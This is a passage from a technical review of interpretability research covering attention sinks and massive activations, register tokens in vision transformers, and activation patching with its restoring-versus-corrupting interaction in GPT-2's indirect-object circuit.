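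*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps in between. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, write the huge values, and one or two blocks near the end of the network add opposite values that cancel them, much as the toy network subtracts its 50. In the layers between, rescaling turns every massive token into almost the same vector, with a few large coordinates and the rest close to zero. The massive tokens therefore all produce nearly the same "key", the vector that a head compares with a "query" vector from each position that can attend to the token. If most of a head's queries lie close to that shared key, the head has a sink.

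They also tested whether sinks need massive activations. They call these tests ablations, but they trained new 7-billion-parameter models with altered designs, so the results concern what a network can learn. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio (a measure of how common sinks are) of 46.0%. Adding a rescaling step at each block's output cut the largest activation to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, at 44.7%. Replacing the usual rescaling with a function that acts on each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. Perplexity stayed close to 10 in all three designs. Networks can evidently learn sinks without massive activations, though a network trained with the standard design may still depend on them.

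### Hiding three coordinates in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) edited the smallest GPT-2 model during forward passes to find out what an existing network uses. On 300 texts, tokens in the second half of each text gave the first position an average of 56.3% of their attention in layers 4 to 11.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Each query-key score therefore contains a term that depends only on the key, so a key that aligns with the bias gets a higher score from every position. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a few massive activations, in the coordinates that most affect the key-only term.

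Ran-Milo and colleagues set to zero the weights through which the three massive coordinates enter the key calculation, which has the same effect as zeroing those coordinates only in the input to the keys. Attention to the first position fell to 65.2% of its usual level, while doing the same to three random coordinates left it at 100.0%. Removing the query bias reduced it to 44.7%, and giving position 1 the position vector of position 2 reduced it to 3.0%. Zeroing the first token's embedding left it at 99.7%, so the sink depends on the position and not on which token is there.

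The random control rules out that hiding any three coordinates would have had the same effect. But about two thirds of the sink survived without the massive coordinates, so they are only part of its cause in GPT-2. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), which held the three largest coordinates fixed in several models, reports a difference between architectures that fits this result. In Llama 3 8B the sink depends on a small set of coordinates, so an edit to them can disrupt it, whereas models with GPT-2's type of rescaling produce the sink elsewhere. That comparison used only eight text sequences, and the edit raised the loss in every model. Massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in the language model Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama, which is consistent with their helping to cause it.

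### Removing the attention or removing the value

A researcher can remove a sink's contribution in two places. One edit lowers its attention scores so that heads stop attending to it. The other leaves the attention alone and replaces the value vector that the sink passes on. These can have opposite effects, because softmax hands any attention taken from the sink to other tokens. Suppose a head gives a sink 0.9 of its attention and one other token, with value 10, the remaining 0.1:

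```
                                sink value 0            sink value 5
unedited                        0.9·0 + 0.1·10 = 1      0.9·5 + 0.1·10 = 5.5
sink value set to zero          0 + 0.1·10     = 1      0 + 0.1·10     = 1
attention to the sink removed   1.0·10         = 10     1.0·10         = 10
```

When the sink's value is zero, the head keeps its output small by attending to the sink. Zeroing the value changes nothing, while removing the attention makes the output ten times as large. When the value is 5, the sink contributes to the output, so both edits change it.

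Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of attention sink in trained image models. The two kinds have similar attention patterns, so the researchers first told them apart by measuring the sinks' value vectors and what the heads add to the stream. In the first kind, the value vectors are far shorter than usual. In the second, they have ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector, in varying amounts, to every token. The researchers then edited activations to test whether the two kinds also differ in their effects. With the first kind, zeroing the sink's value or inserting a sink value from another image barely changed the final representations, but inserting an ordinary token's value or removing the attention did. With the second kind, zeroing the value had a large effect, while inserting the head's average sink value or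 a sink value from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. Most of what these sinks pass on is therefore the same for every image, much like the massive activations in Llama 2.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, used both edits on Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They looked for sinks separately in each head at each step, because the most-attended token has no fixed position, unlike in GPT-2. In layer 12, the top token received about 9.5% of the attention on average, and almost all the sinks were text tokens from the prompt.

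For 553 prompts, they removed attention to the top token in every head of that layer. A standard score for how well an image matches its prompt changed by −0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Separate tests that weakened the scores gradually or replaced the sinks' value vectors also showed no loss on this measure. Other measures did show an effect, however. In a smaller test with 64 prompts, in which all heads ignored the same token, the perceptual distance from the original image was 0.347 for the sink and 0.053 for a random token. When ten or more tokens were removed, a model that predicts human preferences gave lower scores for removing sinks than for removing random tokens.

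The random control has the same weakness as the one in Llama 2. Wu and Summa removed equal numbers of tokens, but the sink receives nearly 10% of the attention, while an average token in a sequence of more than 4,000 receives about 0.02%. The sixfold difference may reflect how much attention the edit redistributed, so it doesn't by itself show that sinks carry a special kind of information. It's also hard to compare this sink with GPT-2's, which receives more than half of the attention.

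### When weakening a sink helps

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, tried to weaken sinks without removing them. They traced the massive activations in Qwen3 4B and other language models to a single layer and found that sinks appear in the next layer. They argue that the massive token makes attention less responsive to the text because it looks nearly the same for every input. From that layer on, they masked the coordinates of the input to attention that the rescaling step amplifies most.

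On a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 4B, this edit raised accuracy on all five tests without further training. The gains ranged from 0.09 points on StrategyQA to 0.85 on ARC-Challenge and averaged about half a point. The edit also weakened the sinks, and Shi and colleagues conclude that reducing their dominance works better than eliminating them. The zeroing results in Llama 2 and Mistral show that removing massive activations completely can badly damage some models. But the gains are small, and the mask also changes the heads' input in other ways, so the weaker sinks may not have caused the improvement.

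### Disagreements about cause and function

Sun, Chen and colleagues treat massive activations as the source of attention sinks, as do Shi and colleagues. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think the link comes from one way of arranging the rescaling steps, and they put more weight on the size of the attention heads and the length of the training texts. Ran-Milo and colleagues find no universal cause, since each of the three parts of the GPT-2 mechanism is missing from some other architecture that still has sinks. Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate the trained network from the networks that training could have produced. Llama can produce its sinks through massive activations while a model with a different design learns them another way, just as the second unit in the earlier two-unit example could take over after retraining.

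The disagreement about what sinks do is harder to settle. In the 2024 account, sinks supply a constant to attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks push some heads towards nearby words. Fesser and colleagues argue that some sinks silence a head, while others send the same update to every token. According to Wu and Summa, the sinks in an image generator aren't necessary for its images to match the prompt. These claims come from different models and measures, so several could be true.

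Zeroing the four activations in Llama 2 couldn't have decided between these accounts. It showed that this network, on these texts, depends on large values in those places at layer 2, and replacing them with their averages showed that constants are enough. Neither edit shows what later layers do with those constants. Similarly, setting h to 50 in the toy unit shows that the output falls by 1 without the signal s, but it would fall by the same amount whether s was a count, the output of a detector or a copy of something an earlier layer computed.

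## Register tokens in vision models, added by an edit or by retraining

Besides its patch tokens, a vision transformer usually has a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Every token can attend to every other, unlike in a language model. In many trained vision transformers, a few patch tokens have vectors far longer than the rest and attract much of the class token's attention. These outliers are a counterpart to the massive activations in language models. Researchers have moved them out of the patch tokens by training new models with extra tokens and by editing activations in existing models.

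### Outlier tokens and trained registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues came across the outliers while studying DINOv2, an image model trained without labels (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). An algorithm called LOST, which finds the main object in a picture from similarities between patches, had worked well with the earlier model DINO but did badly with DINOv2. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which is trained with labels, also had them.

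Outliers tend to fall on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues fitted linear models to single tokens to find out what information they held. These models predicted a token's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy from ordinary tokens and 22.8% from outliers, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. But a classifier for types of aircraft reached 79.1% accuracy from one outlier token, compared with 17.1% from one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

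They therefore trained models with additional tokens for this purpose, called registers. A register starts from the same learned vector for every image, and the program discards its output at the end. In models trained this way, no patch had an outlying norm, and the high norms appeared in the registers instead. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, though they used four in most experiments. With registers, LOST found the object in 55.4% of VOC 2007 images for DINOv2, up from 35.3%, and in 27.1% for DeiT-III, up from 11.7%. For OpenCLIP, its score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

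Networks trained with registers learn to use them, but we can't infer from this whether an existing network could still work if its outliers were moved elsewhere.

### Finding the neurons that create outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tested this by editing activations. They began with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a 12-layer model, and recorded the largest patch norm after each attention block and each MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. The norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and strong attention from the class token to single patches appeared directly afterwards. They then compared the activations of that MLP's neurons at the top outlier patch with those at a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations at the outlier. These neurons were active at all the outlier positions in an image and almost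 nowhere else.

To find such neurons automatically, their algorithm does the following:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for this model).
2. For each MLP neuron in the layers before the outliers form, average its activation over the marked patches, then over the images.
3. Return the neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues kept ten and called them register neurons.

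This ranking only finds neurons whose activity coincides with outliers. To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues edited them during the forward pass. For each neuron, they took its highest activation at any token, copied it to a chosen position, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch gained a high norm and attention from the class token, and the other patches lost both. They also arranged outliers in the shape of a heart by choosing several positions.

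As a control, they made the same kind of edit to random neurons, using as many in each layer as there were register neurons. The chosen patch did not become an outlier. In case the random neurons' activations had been too small, they repeated the test with the register neurons' highest activations copied into them, and the patch still did not become an outlier. A large activation therefore isn't enough to create one. The register neurons examined had unusually large outgoing weights in the same few coordinates, while random neurons did not.

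The procedure also worked on DINOv2 ViT-L/14, but with different settings: 45 neurons, a threshold of 150, and layers up to 17. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that such hand-chosen settings make the method hard to transfer to other architectures. This objection is about how easily the neurons can be found in a new model, and it doesn't weaken the causal result in the models where Jiang and colleagues found them.

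### Moving the activations to a blank token

An outlier inside the image costs the model some local information, so Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, initially a vector of zeros, and moved the activations there. They call this token a test-time register. Suppose an image has four patches, with outliers at patches 2 and 4. For one register neuron, the edits look like this (the numbers are invented):

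```
                         patch 1   patch 2   patch 3   patch 4   added token
unedited                   0.1       9         0.2       7           –
set to zero                0         0         0         0           –
moved to patch 1           9         0         0         0           –
moved to the new token     0         0         0         0           9
```

The edit replaces several outliers with a single one that has the highest value. "Moving" is therefore a slightly loose description, because the 7 at patch 4 isn't moved anywhere.

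Jiang and colleagues measured the effect with zero-shot classification, in which OpenCLIP chooses the class name whose text vector best matches the image vector. This test is fairly sensitive because there is no newly fitted classifier to compensate for a shift in the image vector. The unedited ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 71.3% on ImageNet. Zeroing the register neurons reduced this to 55.6%, while moving their activity to the added token instead left it at 71.3%. The larger ViT-L/14 scored 76.4% both with and without a test-time register.

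Zeroing the neurons and moving their activity to the new token have the same effect on the image patches, so the 15.7-point difference must come from the added token and the large activations it carries. OpenCLIP needs those activations during the forward pass, but for this task they don't have to be in the image patches.

Another use of the edit gives evidence that outliers destroy local information. CLIP models often misclassify an object when another object's name is written on it. On about 1,000 photographs of such objects, the text caused OpenAI's CLIP to misclassify the object 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches containing the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text with its average colour (7.6%). Darcet and colleagues had shown that outlier tokens contain little local information, but this could be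 because outliers form only on patches that had little to begin with. Here the patches contained text that affected the classification, and turning them into outliers removed most of that effect.

### Replacing the token with a constant

Jiang and colleagues also tried to do without the high-norm token altogether. They recorded the key and value vectors that a test-time register produced in each attention head and averaged them over 1,000 images. Then they zeroed the register neurons, left out the added token, and gave each head the averaged key k′ and value v′ as an extra item to attend to:

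```
attention weights   (a_1, ..., a_n, a') = softmax(q·k_1, ..., q·k_n, q·k')   (scores divided by √d)
head's mixture      a_1·v_1 + ... + a_n·v_n + a'·v'
```

Here q is the query, n is the number of tokens, and d is the dimension of the key vectors. The vectors k′ and v′ are the same for every image, but the attention weight a′ depends on the query. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no token in any layer had an outlying norm.

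Given this result, the zeroing experiment shows only that OpenCLIP depends on the effect the large activations have on attention. A fixed key and value in each head can produce the same effect without any large activation in the residual stream. The averaging also removes any information the register held about the particular image, so this model doesn't need that information to classify ImageNet pictures.

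One possible reason is that the outliers mainly give heads a place to attend that has little effect on their output. Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's outliers seem to disappear from its value vectors, as if the value matrix maps them to nearly zero. If so, zeroing the register neurons would shift attention from the outliers to patches with ordinary values, as in the earlier example of removing attention from a sink. But Jiang and colleagues didn't separate the effects of k′ and v′, so this is only a hypothesis.

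### The edited model beside the retrained one

DINOv2's developers released versions with and without trained registers, which allows a direct comparison. Jiang and colleagues edited the version without registers. In the first three columns below, a linear model predicts the answer from the network's unchanged features. The last column gives the percentage of images in which LOST found the object.

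| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap, ADE20k | Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | Object discovery, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unedited | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 | 30.9 |

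The edit changed object discovery the most, closing 21.6 points of the 24.0-point gap between the two released DINOv2 models. These scores are the best from a search over several layers and kinds of feature, so they are somewhat optimistic for every model. On OpenCLIP, the edit made almost no difference to object discovery. This fits what Darcet and colleagues found with trained registers. They suggest this is because LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which were already nearly free of outliers.

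The added token also contains similar information to a trained register. A linear classifier given only the test-time register from DINOv2 reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as with an original outlier token, compared with 83.1% for a trained register and 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. The added token starts as zeros for every image, so it must gain this information during the forward pass, probably mostly through attention in the later layers.

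But the edited and retrained models aren't equivalent. Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's attention map into a mask separating the object from the background. DINOv2 with a test-time register scored about the same as the unedited model on the mask's overlap with the correct regions (38.9 and 38.3) and on pixel accuracy (87.6 for both). The model with trained registers had lower overlap (33.9) but higher pixel accuracy (91.4). Spreading the activations over five test-time registers instead of one hardly changed the update that registers send to other tokens in attention (cosine similarity 0.985). Merging the four trained registers into one token changed it more (0.834), so trained registers probably do something besides holding large activations.

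Jiang and colleagues caution that the DINOv2 model with registers was trained independently. Its 0.4-point advantage on ImageNet and remaining 2.4-point advantage in object discovery could come from a different random start or a different course of training. They also tested few models and edited only neurons, although attention layers or position information may help create outliers. No OpenCLIP model with trained registers was publicly available, so they could compare editing with retraining only on DINOv2.

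*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) describes a procedure between editing and retraining. A student model starts with the same weights as a frozen teacher, plus additional register parameters, but further training still changes the student's weights.

Trained registers are practical for a model that someone is going to train anyway, because four of them add less than 2% to the computation, according to Darcet and colleagues. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found similar outliers in a model trained on industrial-scale data and reports gains from registers of 0.8% on a video test and 0.3% on ImageNet. The edit is more useful for models that already exist. For example, Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which answers questions about pictures. The model's average score over eight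 tests stayed at 46.2, and the language model no longer attended to stray background patches.

### Whether the contents of a register matter

A classifier can read the class of an image from a register even if the network doesn't use this information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested trained registers by replacing their vectors after every block with zeros, averages over a dataset, matched random noise, or the registers of other images.

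| Register vectors | DINOv2 with registers, ImageNet accuracy | DINOv3, ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Set to zero | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Average | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| From other images | 67.8 | 62.0 |

Segmentation and patch matching between images followed the same pattern. By contrast, setting the class token to its average reduced accuracy to chance level, 0.1%, so the method can detect dependence on image-specific content where it exists. In DINOv3, every replacement except zero left the patch vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 to the originals, so the image-specific part of its registers evidently has little influence on the patches. DINOv2 is more informative because its patch vectors did shift, to a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and accuracy still held. Both results agree with the constant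 key and value in OpenCLIP, even though Jiang and colleagues worked on a model that had never had registers.

For other tasks the contents of the registers do matter. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the output of a frozen DINOv2 model, with or without its four registers. Including the registers reduced the average pixel error by 3.28%. The researchers also altered the colours of an image and gave the decoder the registers from the altered version together with the patches from the original. The average colour of the reconstruction moved about halfway towards that of the altered image. A decoder that received only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects.

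Parodi and colleagues limited their conclusion to tests such as classification and segmentation, and said image generation remained an open question. The two sets of results are compatible because registers carry colour information that classification doesn't need. Drexlin and colleagues' decoder learned to read that information, so their experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses it.

The evidence for test-time registers is weaker. Hong and colleagues report that in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the features of these registers vary more smoothly than those of the class token or the average patch, and that this smoothness correlates moderately with how much of an image consists of broad, gradual variation. However, they measured smoothness across the coordinates of the feature vector, not across the image. When they used tokens derived from this structure to guide a frozen image generator, a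 standard measure of the difference between generated and real images improved only from 20.5 to 20.1.

### Other architectures, and problems registers don't solve

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 experiments and extended them to more models. In the largest DINOv2, they confirmed the main findings that outliers tend to form in repetitive areas and hold little local but much global information. They also confirmed that the version with trained registers has clean attention maps and slightly higher accuracy (87.29% instead of 86.90%). But model size doesn't reliably predict outliers, since the small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have them and the two smallest DINOv2 models they examined don't.

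Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches in DINOv2-L that attracted strong attention without having a high norm, and concluded that attention artifacts and high-norm tokens are separate. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues, who removed the attention artifacts in a DINOv2-L model by moving its high-norm tokens. The results may differ because the two groups measured the norm at different layers. Baxevanakis and colleagues used the output of the last layer, while Jiang and colleagues used the layer before because they had noticed that outlier norms drop in the last one. A patch could have a high norm for several layers and attract attention, but have an ordinary norm at the output.

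The findings carry over less well to hierarchical models, which restrict attention to local windows or merge patches as the layers proceed. Baxevanakis and colleagues classified images from a single token and compared ordinary tokens with the 2% that had the highest norms:

| Model | From an ordinary token | From a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.04% | 68.33% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.22% | 69.48% |
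| DINOv2, small (no outliers) | 55.61% | 57.00% |
| Swin-S (hierarchical) | 74.12% | 76.16% |
| PVT-b2 (hierarchical) | 69.29% | 63.54% |

In PVT-b2, high-norm tokens are worse than ordinary ones for recognising the image, so they don't seem to play the role that Darcet and colleagues described. Baxevanakis and colleagues didn't try the test-time edit on any of these models, so it is still unknown whether a few neurons control the outliers in Swin or PVT.

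Removing the outliers doesn't necessarily make patch features local, either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the labelled object. The figure was 42.7% for a standard vision transformer and 41.5% for one with trained registers. For OpenCLIP, the corresponding figures were 39.8% and 37.6%. A ResNet, which has no attention, reached 68.4%. They argue that a vision transformer spreads information about the object into background patches because its training scores only the description of the whole image, and that high norms are a later symptom of this.

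Training curves and experiments with altered designs support that argument. In Shi, Yu and Yang's standard model, the share of correctly placed patches was low from the start of training and barely changed as accuracy rose, whereas outliers appeared in DINOv2 only after a third of training. When they confined attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model, the share rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. They didn't report this measure for DINOv2 with registers, the model in which object discovery improved most. For OpenCLIP, their result agrees with the LOST scores, which neither trained nor test-time registers improved by more than 0.1 points on VOC 2007.

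## Swapping activations between two inputs

Patching can be more selective than zeroing a component or inserting its average, because the replacement comes from a second input that differs from the first in a way the researcher chose. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian helps show where the model represents the language, and using "The Louvre is in" instead helps show where it represents the landmark.

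### One swap, step by step

The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is an altered version that doesn't. The two should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store its activations.
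2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, between the right answer and a chosen wrong one. Zhang and Nanda rescale it:

```
effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)
```

Suppose the clean input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted one is "The Colosseum is in", and LD is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the swap, the effect is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75. The researcher then repeats the third step for every head or layer of interest and compares the effects.

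This procedure, which researchers often call "denoising", restores a clean value in a corrupted run. The opposite procedure, "noising", inserts a corrupted value into a clean run and measures how far the logit difference falls. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether that value is necessary to maintain it.

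An imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the difference between corrupting and restoring activations. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit for "Prize" when it receives both words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Restoring only the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron recovers the behaviour, because its stored value was computed from the clean input.

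### What the input pair picks out

A swap can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two inputs. With the Colosseum and the Louvre, any component that establishes that the answer should be a place probably has the same activations in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing, however important the component is.

The best-known results come from the task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt such a sentence, and each one traces different information:

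| Corrupted names | What differs from "Mary and John … John" |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | the right answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | the right answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the names, and whether one is repeated |

The choice can determine which heads a researcher finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the subject (the first row of the table) and restored heads one at a time, they found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

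Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing a name with adding random noise to its token vector. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model tested on factual prompts, the effect of restoring MLPs under noise peaked around layer 16, at two to five times the peak with a replaced name. In GPT-2 small, the name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, their attention to the two names was almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise disrupted the name movers as well as removing information. They therefore recommend replacing the name with another one wherever possible.

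### What the metric picks out

Some heads raise the logits of all names in the sentence. Their effect cancels out of the logit difference, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John. The probability of "Mary" also depends on whether the model expects a name at all, and it doesn't rise evenly with the logit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

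Measuring probability can also miss heads that make the right answer less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They missed one of two known harmful heads with this metric but detected both with the logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they missed both.

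The logit difference can also be misleading. In the Eiffel Tower example, it went from −4 to 4. A swap that only damages the model, leaving "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely, would bring it to 0, which counts as an effect of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. They still trust the logit difference most, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so changes the logits by roughly a fixed amount.

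### Why restoring and corrupting disagree

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses causal mediation analysis to work out what the two directions measure. This branch of statistics splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that bypasses it. In a transformer, part of the effect always bypasses any given component, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it.

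Let m be the activation of the component under study and b everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. The output measure is then Y(m, b). With the subscript 1 for clean values and 0 for corrupted ones, four runs are possible:

```
restoring m:    PIE = Y(m1, b0) − Y(m0, b0)     pure indirect effect
corrupting m:   NIE = Y(m1, b1) − Y(m0, b1)     natural indirect effect

INT = NIE − PIE
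    = Y(m1, b1) − Y(m0, b1) − Y(m1, b0) + Y(m0, b0)
```

Rearranging gives NIE = PIE + INT. PIE and NIE both measure the effect of the same change to m, but the rest of the network has corrupted values for PIE and clean values for NIE. The interaction, INT, is how much the effect of m depends on b. The names can be confusing because Judea Pearl, who defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that term for what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

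Two tiny networks show how large the disagreement can be. In both, m = b = x, the clean input is x = 1, and the corrupted input is x = 0. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

| m | b | y = ReLU(m + b − 1) | y = 1 − ReLU(1 − m − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

```
                              restoring m     corrupting m    interaction
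y = ReLU(m + b − 1)           0 − 0 = 0       1 − 0 = 1        1
y = 1 − ReLU(1 − m − b)       1 − 0 = 1       1 − 1 = 0       −1
```

Both networks output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and m has the same values in both networks. On these values, ReLU(m + b − 1) is a logical AND, which needs both signals, and 1 − ReLU(1 − m − b) is a logical OR, which needs only one. A researcher who only restores m would therefore call it irrelevant in the AND network and fully responsible in the OR network, and a researcher who only corrupts m would conclude the reverse.

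Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates among the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as part of an AND if they found it only by corrupting, as part of an OR if only by restoring, and as additive if both ways. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For the supposed ANDs, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For the supposed ORs, removing one did little damage. For the additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results match the predictions, though Chen and colleagues note that the sorting can go wrong if one direction yields many more connections than the other. Circuits found using both directions also reproduced the model's output no better than those found by corrupting alone.

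The two directions also give different results in larger models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that, in swaps on 71 pairs of prompts, corrupting the attention output of layer 24 had a much larger effect than restoring it. If both effects are measured on the same scale, this difference is a positive interaction, as in the AND network.

### When the interaction vanishes

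For smooth networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive

```
INT = δ_Mᵀ · H̄ · δ_B
```

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives, which measure how curved the rest of the computation is, averaged over the region of the residual stream between the four runs. For example, if the output is (m + b)², the second derivative is 2 everywhere. When m and b both go from 0 to 1, the formula gives 1 · 2 · 1 = 2, which matches the result from the four runs, 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

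The interaction is therefore zero if the component has the same output on both inputs, or if everything around it does. It is also zero if the effects of changing m and b add up, as they do when the later computation is affine over the relevant region. This last condition holds in most of the networks that researchers compile from known programs to test their methods.

A network can meet the condition for one pair of inputs and fail it for another. The formula doesn't apply at ReLU's kink, where its input is zero, but the kink has the same effect as curvature. In the AND network, m + b goes from 0 to 2 and crosses the kink at 1. If the corrupted input is x = 0.6 instead of 0, m + b stays between 1.2 and 2, where the network is linear. Restoring m and corrupting it then both change the output by 0.4, and the interaction disappears. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the activations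 of six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wanted to explain how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object. A simple method would be to list the names in the sentence, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do something like this:

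- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, the latter with help from previous-token heads, detect that "John" has appeared before and where.
- S-inhibition heads pass this information to the last position, where it makes the name movers avoid "John" (S stands for subject).
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers do the same but lower the logit of the name they attend to.
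- Backup name movers take over some of the copying when the name movers are missing.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a swap that changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. After finding the name movers, they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, then repeated the search from those heads.

They also used carefully chosen pairs to find out what information a group of heads passes on. Duplicate-token and induction heads could be passing on either the repeated name or its position. When the inserted activations came from sentences where the position differed, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. With a different name in the same position, it was less than 8%. So these heads mostly pass on the repeated name's position.

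The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56 when Wang and colleagues set all other heads to their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compared the remaining logit differences. These stayed close for random sets of heads, but they also found sets by searching that made the two differ by up to 3.09, so the 26 heads in the circuit are evidently not the complete mechanism.

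### What a head is worth in each direction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each corrupted sentence had the same structure as the clean one but three unrelated names. In the results below, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. A positive effect means the head's clean output raises the logit difference.

| Head | Role | Restoring it (pure) | Interaction | Corrupting it (natural) |
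|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

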